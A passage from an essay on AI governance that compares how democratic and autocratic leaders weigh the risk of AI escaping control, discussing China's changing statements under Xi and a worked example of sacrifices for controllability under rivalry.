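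Democracies also differ from each other, and autocracies from each other, at least as much as democracies differ from autocracies. Burnham and Trump both won power through elections, but Burnham sounds more like Xi, and Putin has sounded more like Trump. American policy changed within days when Trump replaced Joe Biden, although the country's institutions stayed the same.

China's change of tone is hard to explain by what Xi stands to lose. He had about as much to lose in 2023 as in 2026, but he spoke of AI escaping control only in 2026. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, offers a better explanation. While Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating their use was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, officials talk about their safety more. Lu adds that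 China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

Xi might therefore have become more worried because the danger had come closer, and he might now see more of the true risk. He might also have noticed that a country with nearly the best AI needs to look responsible if it wants to sell it abroad and lead international bodies. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. China's interest in international rules goes back to at least October 2023. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements, including one from that month that supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. China was further behind then, so it could have been sincere or simply hoping to restrain those ahead of it.

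Elected leaders have mixed motives too. Burnham wants a successful G20 presidency, and Newsom governs the state where many of the AI companies pay taxes. But their critics can question them publicly about those motives and demand documents, whereas nobody can do that to Xi.

Rivalry makes the comparison even harder because everybody has to give up more to keep AI controllable. If each unit of control in the worked example required five times the sacrifice, the elected leader, the company and the autocrat who sees a tenth of the risk would all choose none, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. The autocrat who sees the whole risk would still choose 4.2 units. If the race is that intense, the lack of any visible sacrifice in Beijing is mild evidence that Xi isn't that autocrat, but he could also be making sacrifices for control that foreigners can't see.
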